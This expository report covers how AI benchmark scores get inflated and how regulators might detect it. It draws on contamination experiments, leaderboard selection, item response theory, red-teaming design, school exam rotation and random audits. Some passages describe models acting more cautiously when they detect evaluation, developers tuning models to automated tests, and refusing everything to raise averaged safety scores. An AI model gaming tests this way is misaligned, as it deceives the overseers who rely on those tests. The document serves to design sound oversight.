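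A leak can also be detectable before it affects the score. Training on a single copy of the test made its text more predictable to almost all the models than the researchers estimate any amount of clean training would have. They extrapolated that estimate from a trend in small models, but an auditor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word might still detect contamination that comparing scores would miss.

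The experiment doesn't show how many copies of MATH would inflate a commercial model's score. MATH has about 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest model in the experiment trained on about 7 billion, so 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies would make up about 0.001%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra fresh text diluted the effect, so the same number of copies might do less in a commercial model. But commercial models are also thousands of times larger, and larger models memorize more easily.

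Developers can avoid this dilution by adding the test later, when they train a finished model further on a small set of examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports such an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model. One version trained on 15,000 clean examples. Another trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire tests, or 13,735 examples in total. The contaminated version averaged 53.3% across the six tests, compared with 42.5% for the clean one. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%. The contaminated version therefore closed more than half of the gap between the two clean versions, with about a hundredth of the data used for the third. Its score nearly doubled on one mathematics contest, from 21.7% to 40%, but did not improve on another.

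Rewording the questions is an easy way to look for memorization. It looks very effective in the MATH experiment because those models were too small to solve such problems and could score only by copying the exact text. A capable model may learn something more flexible from a leaked test, such as which method each type of problem needs. In the LeakScale experiment described earlier, part of the gain survived rewording. A large drop after rewording is therefore good evidence of memorization, provided that the new wording is no harder, but a small drop does not show that a model was not trained on the test.

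Rewording can go wrong in other ways too. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and tested six models on the original and rewritten versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5% on questions that described the main subject indirectly. These results are hard to draw conclusions from. An indirect description makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, scored 9 points higher on them than on the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a grading problem. The average drop on the indirect questions is also inconsistent, at 11.5 points in the paper's breakdown by subject and 7 in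 its breakdown by model.

Schaeffer and colleagues found another possible check for memorized answers. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and testers can often adjust how much. When the researchers increased the randomness, the score of a model trained on 1,000 copies of the test fell by a factor of about 40, while models with little contamination lost about half their score. One wrong word can ruin a memorized solution, but a model that works through the problem can often recover. A regulator could run each test at two settings and investigate any model whose score collapses, although nobody has shown that this works on large commercial models.

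### Choosing the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts and vote on models' answers, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Because the prompts come from users, a model can't simply memorize them, but its score can still be inflated in other ways.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about 2 million of these votes and found that the site let some companies test many models privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants in the weeks before it released Llama 4, plus 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, so their findings call for some caution, though they also ran a test of their own.

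In that test, they submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

The margin of error on each score was about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap between the identical copies. A company that can discard its unlucky results benefits from this chance variation. If a developer submitted 27 identical models with that margin of error, and the errors were independent, the best score would be about 22 points above the models' true level on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from choosing among them is genuine, but the published score doesn't show how much.

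Companies also receive the prompts that visitors type into Chatbot Arena, and Singh and colleagues tested whether training on them helps. They trained versions of one model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the site. When that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. A regulator that takes fresh questions from the same source every year could have the same problem, because last year's questions would be good practice for this year's.

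Cruz and Aji propose a sealed exam that would address both memorization and selection. Each developer submits one final model before anyone outside a small committee sees the tasks. The types of task are also secret, so a developer gets one attempt and can't tailor its model to the format. The organizers run every model with the same software and publish the tasks afterward. Mandated evaluations could borrow most of this, but a regulator would need to replace the whole test after each round and might not want to publish questions about dangerous subjects. Cruz and Aji also point out that benchmarks with one public and one private set still let developers optimize for the type of task.

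### Tests of safety behavior

These comparisons all measure how well models do a task or how much users like their answers. It is much less clear whether safety scores are inflated to a similar degree. A regulator could find out by comparing refusal rates on published and private prompts of equal difficulty. Suitable private prompts exist. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran some from the AILuminate safety benchmark on one of Google's models without showing them to Google.

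Even without new questions, researchers can check what the existing safety tests measure. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analyzed the answers of up to 192 models to eight public safety benchmarks. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. They used a statistical method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. The probability that a model gives the answer the benchmark rewards is

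1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The question's discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability.

The researchers found that the eight safety benchmarks measure more than one underlying trait. Three traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the variation between models, while a single trait explains 47%. Models that did well on two of the main tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77) on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous.

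An average of these scores can therefore reward a model for refusing too much. Five of the eight benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard tests purely for needless refusal. A model that refused every request would get about 100% on the five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83% across those six. Keeping the questions secret would not prevent this, but a regulator can prevent it by setting separate pass marks for harmful and harmless requests.

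The names of the three traits are less certain than the numbers, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that the names are only labels for patterns in the data. The traits may also partly reflect how each benchmark grades its answers. The two benchmarks in the contextual-harm group are the only ones that grade answers by searching for particular phrases, and all four in the refusal group use a language model as the judge.

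Item response theory can also make tests much shorter. A question is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing it. Among questions with equal discrimination, one that a model passes half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it passes 99% of the time. A computer can therefore choose each question based on the model's previous results. With about ten questions chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a model's full score on three of the benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than with ten random questions. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar method needed about a hundredth of the questions on some benchmarks, but saved less on benchmarks whose questions all separate good models from bad ones about equally well.

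Shorter tests would let a regulator test more often and reveal fewer questions each time. But a program that always picks the most informative question will reuse a few questions heavily. If it starts with the same estimate for every model, every model gets the same first question, and a provider that logs its traffic could soon collect the heavily used ones. The program could instead choose at random among the 50 most informative questions, though the results would be somewhat less precise.

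Some models can recognize when they are being tested and behave differently, even when the questions are secret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested two ways of catching this. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout the test or only in certain parts of it. The first check looks for odd patterns, such as a model failing easy questions but passing hard ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, it caught 80% to 100% of the models that were cautious only in parts. It caught just 35% of those cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary strict models.

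The second check compares a model's ability on a 40-question test with an earlier estimate for the same model. It caught 84% of the models that were cautious throughout, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all the altered models. A regulator could use the second check only on a model that is supposed to be unchanged, because a new version that the developer has made safer will also score higher than the old one. The models in the experiment were following simple instructions, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that a model trained to evade the checks might be harder to catch.

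### Red-teaming as a regulatory test

The shortened tests adapt only by choosing from a fixed list of questions, whereas human red-teamers invent their own. The UK AI Security Institute's 2024 blog post *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways its experts work. In one, they check whether a model will help with each step of a planned scenario, such as a particular crime. In the other, they start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model will help them pursue it.

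A fixed test estimates how often a model fails on a certain kind of request, while red-teaming shows whether a skilled person can make it fail and how much work that takes. A model might refuse 99.9% of the requests on a fixed list and still have a weakness that lets an expert get around all of its restrictions. That weakness would hardly matter for ordinary users, but it would matter a great deal to a regulator worried about a few determined criminals.

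A rule that fails any model the red team can break would currently fail them all. Every system that AISI had tested was vulnerable to some kind of bypass, according to a press release, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which accompanied the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A more useful measure is the effort it takes, such as the number of expert hours until the first serious failure. To turn this into a test, the regulator has to decide several things before the session starts:

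- **Budget:** how many experts take part, for how long, and with what software and computing power.
- **Access:** whether they test the product that the public uses or a version with some safeguards switched off.
- **Failure:** what the model has to do to fail, and who judges it.
- **Stopping rule:** whether the session ends at the first failure or runs until the budget is gone.

The stopping rule affects what the regulator learns. Stopping at the first failure takes less work and is enough to measure how long that failure took to find. Using the whole budget shows whether the model has one weakness or many. If the experts decide when to stop as they go, they may stop early on a model they expect to be safe and keep testing one they distrust.

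Many sessions will end without a failure, and the regulator must count those hours too. Suppose five experts get 20 hours each. Two break the model, after 6 and 14 hours, and the other three run out of time. The average for the two who succeeded is 10 hours, which makes the model look weaker than it is. Together, the five experts worked 80 hours and found two failures, so a better estimate is one failure per 40 expert hours. With only two failures, this estimate is very uncertain. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 95% range runs from about one per 11 hours to one per 330.

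Under the same assumption, a model's chance of getting through a session without a failure is exp(−T/M), where T is the total expert hours and M is the average number of hours it takes to find a failure.

| Average expert hours to a failure | Chance of passing a 50-hour test | Chance of passing a 150-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 37% | 5% |
| 100 | 61% | 22% |
| 400 | 88% | 69% |

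A 50-hour session is a poor test of whether a model can withstand 50 hours of attack, because a model that breaks after 50 hours on average would pass more than a third of the time. Tripling the session to 150 hours would reduce this to 5%, but would also fail nearly a third of models that last 400 hours on average. These figures assume that attackers succeed at a constant rate, which is a simplification. Experts learn about a model while attacking it and eventually run out of ideas, so ten people working for ten hours each will not necessarily get the same result as one person working for 100.

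Budgets of this size are hard to fit in before a release. AISI's post describes three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days. If the results are worrying, the institute adds one to two weeks of manual work. Full expert red-teaming takes several weeks, and the institute reserves it for large jumps in capability or worrying results at the second level. This saves a lot of expert time, but a model that does well on the automated tests may never undergo expert red-teaming. AISI says how often the quicker tests miss something is an open question. A developer that tuned its model to the automated tests would benefit most from such a gap, so a regulator could red-team some models at random, whatever their earlier results.

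### Why red teams disagree

Two competent teams can get very different results from the same model. A chemist will notice dangerous advice that a programmer misses, and one team may know a technique that the other has never seen. Teams also use different tools, which made a large difference in the Naptime experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in mid-2026 that raising an AI agent's compute limit changes how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve. AISI noted in a 2024 post that red-teamers usually test each scenario only once, so the team's skill often can't be distinguished from luck.

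Vulnerability totals are even harder to compare than times. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its exercise with the company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, while biosecurity red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens. These totals depend on how many people took part, how long they worked, and whether ten versions of one trick count as one vulnerability or ten, so they don't show that the agents were a thousand times less safe.

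A regulator can estimate how many weaknesses a model has by giving it to two teams that don't talk to each other and comparing what they find. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct weaknesses, the other finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about a quarter of all of them. This puts the total at about 60, of which the two teams have found 30. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses first.

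According to the UK government's press release, AISI's red-teamers took minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules and several hours for a next-generation model, about 40 times as long. If each time came from a single success and successes arrive at a constant rate, two equally safe models would show an increase this large only about 2% of the time. The increase is therefore probably real, but its size would be very uncertain, with a 95% range from almost no improvement to about 1,600 times. A fivefold increase based on one success per model would be weak evidence, since chance alone would produce it about 17% of the time.

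Red-teamers' skill also changes over time. After a year of breaking models, they know more and can use newer AI models to help them. If they take four hours to break this year's model and took four hours to break last year's, the new one may well be safer, because the attackers were better. If the best experts have left, the same result may mean the new model is less safe. Developers can also train models against published techniques, and a team that relies on last year's methods will then make the new model look safer than it is.

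One way to distinguish a new model's robustness from the testers' skill is to have the same people also test an older model, in random order and with the same budget. If breaking the old model now takes two hours instead of four, the attackers have probably improved, and the regulator can compare the new model's time with the two-hour result. AISI already runs its automated tests periodically on publicly available models to get such a baseline. A baseline is harder to get with human experts, because anyone who has attacked the old model before will remember what worked. The regulator would need some testers who are new to the old model, and the developer would have to keep that model available, with its safeguards unchanged, throughout the comparison.

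## What school examinations show about replacing questions

Examination boards replace questions because teachers prepare pupils for the ones they expect. As a result, boards have long had to work out whether one year's pupils did better than the previous year's or just had an easier test. The most useful evidence comes from the United States, where many states held schools accountable for test scores and researchers compared those scores with results on other tests.

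### A district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) describes a large, poor urban district that changed its commercial multiple-choice test for third-graders. The researchers agreed not to name the district or the tests, so they called the one used until 1986 Test C and the one used from 1987 Test B. The district published each school's results, and people there regarded the test as high-stakes. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 pupils in 36 schools, where teachers no longer had any reason to prepare for it.

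The table gives the median school's score in grade equivalents, which express a result as a school year and month. The district tested third-graders in spring, when the national average for that grade was 3.7.

| Test | Mathematics | Reading | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (the district's test) | 4.25 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 (the new test) | 3.7 | 3.0 | not given |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
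| Test C, 1990 (the researchers' retest) | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores fell by about half a school year when the district switched to Test B and recovered within three years. But on the old test, Test C, the schools scored four months lower in 1990 than in 1986. Part of the first drop occurred because Test B compared pupils with a more recent national sample that had done better. This can't explain the drop on Test C, since the researchers scored it against the same sample in both years. Reading scores fell even further in 1987 and hardly recovered, so recovery after a change of test isn't inevitable.

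Koretz and colleagues also had some pupils take a second test in 1990, and compared each pupil's two mathematics results:

- **A parallel form of Test B**, with different questions of the same design: the median pupil was at the 78th national percentile on both.
- **The old Test C**: the median pupil was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.
- **A new test of the same content in other formats**, such as open-ended questions: pupils scored 15 percentile points lower than on Test B. The researchers had calibrated the new test in two other districts to allow for its harder formats.

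These results suggest that most of the score inflation didn't come from memorizing particular questions. Teachers seem to have prepared pupils for the way Test B covered and presented mathematics, which helped just as much on new questions of the same design. The results on the parallel form also make it unlikely that pupils did worse on the researchers' tests because they didn't care about them. But pupils took the parallel form a few weeks after the district's test, which weakens this evidence because the extra practice may have hidden a small loss.

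A regulator that replaces each question with a close equivalent is effectively using a parallel form of the same test. In this district, this would have revealed almost no score inflation, while a different test revealed a gap of 16 percentile points.

In the 1980s, almost every American state reported above-average results, a finding known as the "Lake Wobegon effect". Phelps's *Source of Lake Wobegon* blames the inflated scores on lax security and cheating by educators rather than on high stakes. Phelps also objects that the 1991 study concerned an unidentified district and unidentified tests, which makes its results hard to check. But if teachers had drilled pupils on leaked questions, the pupils should have done worse on the parallel form, and they did not.

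### Gains that a second test did not confirm

Kentucky held its schools accountable for results on a state test known as KIRIS. Education Week (2008) reports that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test for which teachers rarely prepare pupils. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, by Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), cites several studies that found state gains two to six times as large as those on NAEP, including Koretz and Barron's study of Kentucky, *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (RAND, 1998), and RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* It also cites a study by Hambleton and others of one state's fourth-grade reading test, on which scores rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average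 pupil to the 77th percentile, with no gain on NAEP.

Some of Kentucky's later improvement was probably real. According to *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997), the state was reporting gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools by 1997. Its NAEP reading scores also rose between 1994 and 1998. That rise was in doubt for a while because NAEP had excluded some pupils with disabilities, but *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a second analysis found it statistically significant. A second test can therefore mislead too, if it leaves out different pupils from one year to the next.

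The average score on New York's eighth-grade mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP score did over a similar period. State education leaders publicly called the results misleading and promised to make the tests less predictable.

New York's tests had new questions each year, but the questions followed patterns. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, looked for the effects of such patterns in question-by-question results from three states' mathematics and English tests. They sorted the questions by the standard (a statement of what pupils should be able to do) that each one tested. Some standards came up year after year and others never did. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger part of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on them. Another possible reason is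 that examiners favor standards central to the subject, which teachers would emphasize anyway.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake by writing new prompts every quarter about the same 12 of 40 hazards. Developers would soon learn which 28 hazards they could neglect. The regulator therefore needs to rotate the hazards as well as the prompts.

Coaching seems to inflate scores less on the SAT, an American college-admission test with confidential questions. This is weak evidence for secrecy. Koretz and colleagues point out that the SAT studies compare coached and uncoached pupils and can only partly adjust for differences between them. SAT coaching also differs from a school spending months preparing pupils for a state test.

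### Item banks and the GRE

Examiners who rotate questions usually keep an item bank, a stock of questions whose difficulty they already know. They can measure the difficulty of a new question by including it, unscored, in a real test. New York has done this and has also tried out questions in separate field tests, where pupils may not try as hard.

An exposure limit caps the share of candidates who see any one question. If a test has L questions and the bank has N, the average question appears in L/N of the tests. A limit of r therefore requires a bank of at least L/r questions, or 500 for a 50-question test with a limit of 10%.

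A retirement rule determines when a question leaves the bank. Examiners can retire a question after a fixed number of uses, or when it becomes easier compared with the rest of the test. If the share of candidates who answer it correctly rises from 50% to 70% while their other results stay the same, the question may have leaked, or teachers may have started to cover it. In some jurisdictions, laws require examiners to publish questions after use, which in practice retires them immediately.

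In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan sent staff to take the new computerized version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a test for admission to American graduate schools. The computerized test drew its questions from a small bank and reused them from one day to the next. Kaplan's staff memorized the questions they saw and reconstructed enough of the bank to show that later candidates could study many of the questions in advance. The Educational Testing Service, which ran the exam, cut back computerized testing and sued Kaplan.

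Test takers who pool the questions they memorize can recover much of a small question bank. Suppose a bank has 600 questions, each test uses 60 of them at random, and each person remembers half of what they see. One person would then recover 5% of the bank, and 20 people together would recover 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 6,000 questions in the bank, the same 20 people would recover less than 10%.

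### Making scores from different versions comparable

When examiners replace questions, the new version is rarely exactly as hard as the old one. Equating is a statistical adjustment for that difference. The usual method uses anchor items, which are questions that appear in both versions.

For example, last year's test and this year's each have 100 questions, including the same 20 anchor items. Candidates averaged 70 on the whole test last year and 66 this year, but both groups averaged 14 on the anchor items. The two groups are therefore probably equally able, which would make this year's test 4 points harder, so the examiners add 4 points to every score from this year. If the pass mark is 70, a candidate with 67 this year passes with an adjusted score of 71, while one who scored 69 last year failed.

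Equating is only as reliable as the anchor items, which examiners must reuse after a whole year's candidates have seen them. Suppose the 20 anchor items leak, and this year's candidates are no more able than last year's. The leak raises their average on the anchor items from 14 to 16, and on the whole test from 66 to 68. The examiners see that the candidates got 80% of the anchor items right, up from 70% last year, and conclude that they would have averaged 80 on last year's test. They therefore treat the new version as 12 points harder and add 12 points to every score. The leak directly raised the average by only 2 points, but after equating the average is inflated by 10, from 70 to 80. Candidates who never saw the leaked questions benefit too, because everyone gets the same adjustment.

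Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, explain that equating assumes that anchor items fairly represent what candidates can do and that the relationship between ability and performance on those items stays the same. Teaching to the test undermines both assumptions, even without a leak. Examiners can look for anchor items that have become easier than the others and drop them, but if all 20 have leaked, none will stand out.

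Anchor items equate two versions of a test more accurately when the versions are very similar, so examiners have a reason to keep the content and style the same from year to year. But that similarity also makes it easier to prepare for the next version. Koretz and Béguin describe work at the Educational Testing Service on templates for producing question variants so close that examiners could treat them as interchangeable.

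### Audit items inside the test

A separate check like NAEP may cover different material, happen only every few years, or matter so little to pupils that they don't try. Koretz and Béguin propose a self-monitoring assessment instead, which places a few unfamiliar questions, called audit items, inside the regular test. If pupils improve on the regular questions but not on the audit items, the difference is a sign of score inflation.

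Some audit items would cover relevant material that the regular questions leave out. Others would test familiar material in an unfamiliar style. For example, questions on the Pythagorean theorem usually have whole-number answers, so a test-preparation book advised pupils to remember that triangles often have sides in the ratio 3:4:5 or 5:12:13. An audit item could give pupils a calculator and a triangle whose third side does not have a whole-number length. A pupil who had learned only the ratios would probably get it wrong.

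Audit items may simply be harder, so examiners need to know how large the gap was before anyone taught to the test. If R is the average on the regular questions and A is the average on the audit items, a simple estimate of inflation is

(R − A) now − (R − A) at the start.

Koretz and Béguin compare several ways to measure the starting gap. If examiners include audit items from the first year, they can measure it directly, but they don't yet know which patterns teachers will exploit, and teachers have longer to notice the audit items. If examiners wait a few years, they can study test-preparation books and aim the audit items at the tricks they teach. By then the regular scores may already be inflated, so examiners will tend to underestimate the inflation. They could avoid this by giving both kinds of question to pupils in another school system that doesn't use the test, but those schools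 would have little reason to cooperate and their pupils might not try.

Koretz and colleagues tried audit items in New York after other evidence had shown score inflation. In one study they put six audit items into short field tests, and in another they put up to four into each version of the state's regular test. In a third, they used regular questions on standards the state had only just started testing. They had no clean baseline for the gap between scores on audit items and other items, so they checked whether the gap was larger among pupils who had probably had the most test preparation. These included pupils who had narrowly missed the proficiency mark the year before and pupils at poorer schools.

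In many of the trials, the gap was larger for those groups, as expected. Some others found nothing. Koretz and colleagues say that each trial had little statistical power, so a null result might mean that there were too few audit items or that they were too similar to the regular questions. The method can detect inflation, but it isn't yet reliable enough to rule it out when a test shows no gap.

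### What changes when the candidate is an AI model

Koretz and Hamilton argued in 2006 that evidence collected when little depends on a school examination is not enough to justify using it for accountability, and *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) calls their demonstration convincing. The same lesson applies directly to AI. Once a benchmark becomes mandatory, a regulator would have to keep checking that it predicts real behavior.

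Exposure limits don't carry over well to AI tests. Truong and colleagues note that people have limited memories and are unlikely to spread much of what they saw. Kaplan needed a team of people to reconstruct part of a question bank, whereas an AI provider that keeps its logs gets an exact copy of every question in a test after one run. The regulator should therefore count how many providers have received a question rather than how many models have answered it.

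The size of the bank depends on how much the regulator trusts developers not to share questions. Suppose ten developers each submit four models a year, and each test has 200 questions. If the regulator never uses a question twice, it needs 8,000 a year. If it reuses questions across developers but never gives the same one to a developer twice, it needs 800. The smaller bank would not be enough if developers exchange questions or use the same cloud provider. Running the models on the regulator's computers would avoid this problem. A regulator could publish retired questions for researchers, but then it could no longer use them as anchor items.

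Equating, however, can be easier with models. A pupil who sits two versions of a test gets tired and learns from the first, but a regulator can run a fixed model on both versions at the same time, starting afresh for each question. It can also rerun old models whenever it writes new questions. The versions then need no questions in common, because the same models' scores on each version link them. Koretz and Béguin call the human equivalent common-persons linking.

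This could work as follows for the two CIFAR-10 models described earlier. One scored 98.4% on the original images and 95.5% on the new ones, and the other scored 85.6% and 73.1%. A straight line through these two points converts 84.3% on the new images into 92% on the old scale. That correction is nearly 8 points, but the correction for the model that scored 95.5% is only about 3, so adding the same number to every score would be wrong. A regulator would need more than two models, with scores spread across the range it cares about. If all the old models score below 50%, their results are little help in adjusting a score of 90%.

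The old models must not have trained on the old questions. If they did, they will score too high on the old version, and the new version will look harder than it is. The regulator will then add too much to every score, as examiners do when anchor items leak. Models that predate the old test are the safest choice if the regulator has kept copies it can run itself, because providers may withdraw or alter models available only over the internet.

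Old models can also supply the starting gap that the New York researchers lacked. In a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, the regular items might be single messages in English, while the audit items might be requests for the same information spread over several turns or placed inside a spreadsheet. Suppose uncontaminated old models of similar strength score 5 points lower on the audit items than on the regular ones. If a new model scores 92% on the regular items and 78% on the audit items, its gap is 14 points, so the estimated inflation is 9 points.

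With 400 regular items and 100 audit items, this estimate has a margin of error of about 8.5 points at 95% confidence, even if the starting gap is known exactly, so the inflation would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 400 audit items, the margin shrinks to about 5 points. A school can't add hundreds of questions to a child's test, but an AI regulator can give a model as many audit items as it is able to write and willing to expose.

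## What surprise and random inspections achieved in other industries

Random audits deter cheating only if auditors report what they find, and auditors who depend on the audited company for work have a reason not to. The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside pollution audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board.

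The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. These safeguards did not work. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably made up at least some of their readings.

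### Auditors the factories could not choose

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the board. Of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, 240 stayed under the old rules, and 233, chosen at random, followed new ones for two years:

1. The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
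2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others earned 40,000 or 35,000.

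Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for airborne particles and that 73% of factories were at 75% to 100% of the limit. When the engineers measured particles at these factories, 59% of their readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the old rules and about 5% under the new ones.

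The new rules do not seem to have worked mainly by attracting more honest auditors. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported a share of compliant readings 18 percentage points lower at the factories under the new rules.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the four researchers' own network, reports a 28% reduction for air and water pollutants combined. The fall was clearer for water pollution, while the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

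The board's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A mild offender therefore had very little to lose from an honest audit.

The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement was due to randomness. There is some evidence that the bonus mattered, because reported pollution at the factories under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. They reason that auditors could take the higher fee and keep inventing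 readings if nobody repeated their measurements, and that factories would still look for lenient auditors if auditors were not randomly assigned. Both points are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

### More inspections chosen by lot

The same four researchers ran another experiment in Gujarat that is closer to a pure test of random inspection, this time using the board's own inspectors. According to J-PAL's summary of the design, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 481 factories had one guaranteed inspection in the first quarter of the year and a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. Another 479 factories were the comparison group. The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, and the board could not choose which of the 481 factories received them.

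*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that extra inspections raised compliance only slightly. The researchers suspect that the extra visits went to the wrong factories, because the random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than those the board chose itself. When free to choose, the board visited half of the factories less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest. In the researchers' simulations, inspections the board targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

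*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency. It estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries, instead of choosing workplaces at random. Both estimates come from models, and neither agency has tried the two methods side by side.

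An AI regulator could target its audits in the same way, for instance at models whose scores have jumped or that users complain about. But it should choose some audits at random. A developer that knows what triggers an audit can avoid the triggers, and a regulator that only looks where it expects problems will miss problems elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues could estimate the value of targeting only because OSHA had assigned some of its inspections at random. A regulator with the staff for 40 audits a year might choose 30 by risk and 10 at random, then compare the problems found in each group.

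### What lasts after the inspectors leave

Inspections can improve behavior only while the inspector is watching, or they can lead to lasting changes. American hospitals provide an example of the first effect. The Joint Commission, which accredits them, inspects each hospital without warning every 18 to 36 months. In *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The patients were covered by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people and some others.

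Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% range 0.01 to 0.22), or about one death fewer per 830 patients. At major teaching hospitals, it was 0.38 points. The real drop was bigger than 99.5% of the changes the researchers found when they randomly shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times.

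The benefit faded soon after the inspectors left, according to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, an article from Harvard Medical School. Hospital infections, which inspectors look for, were no less common during the visits. Staff may have been more attentive to everything, but nobody knows exactly what they did differently.

If an inspection lasts a week and happens every 18 to 36 months, only about 1% of a hospital's patients arrive during one. An improvement that ends with the inspection therefore does very little for the average patient. It also biases what the inspectors measure, because the inspected week is slightly better than a normal one.

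A trial in Denmark did not find that surprise hospital inspections revealed more than announced ones. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 12 public hospitals to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference in how well the two groups met the performance indicators. With only 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a small difference. Hospitals may also be unable to fix much between the announcement and the visit. An AI developer could put a stricter filter in front of its model within hours, so advance notice may matter more for AI than it did in Denmark.

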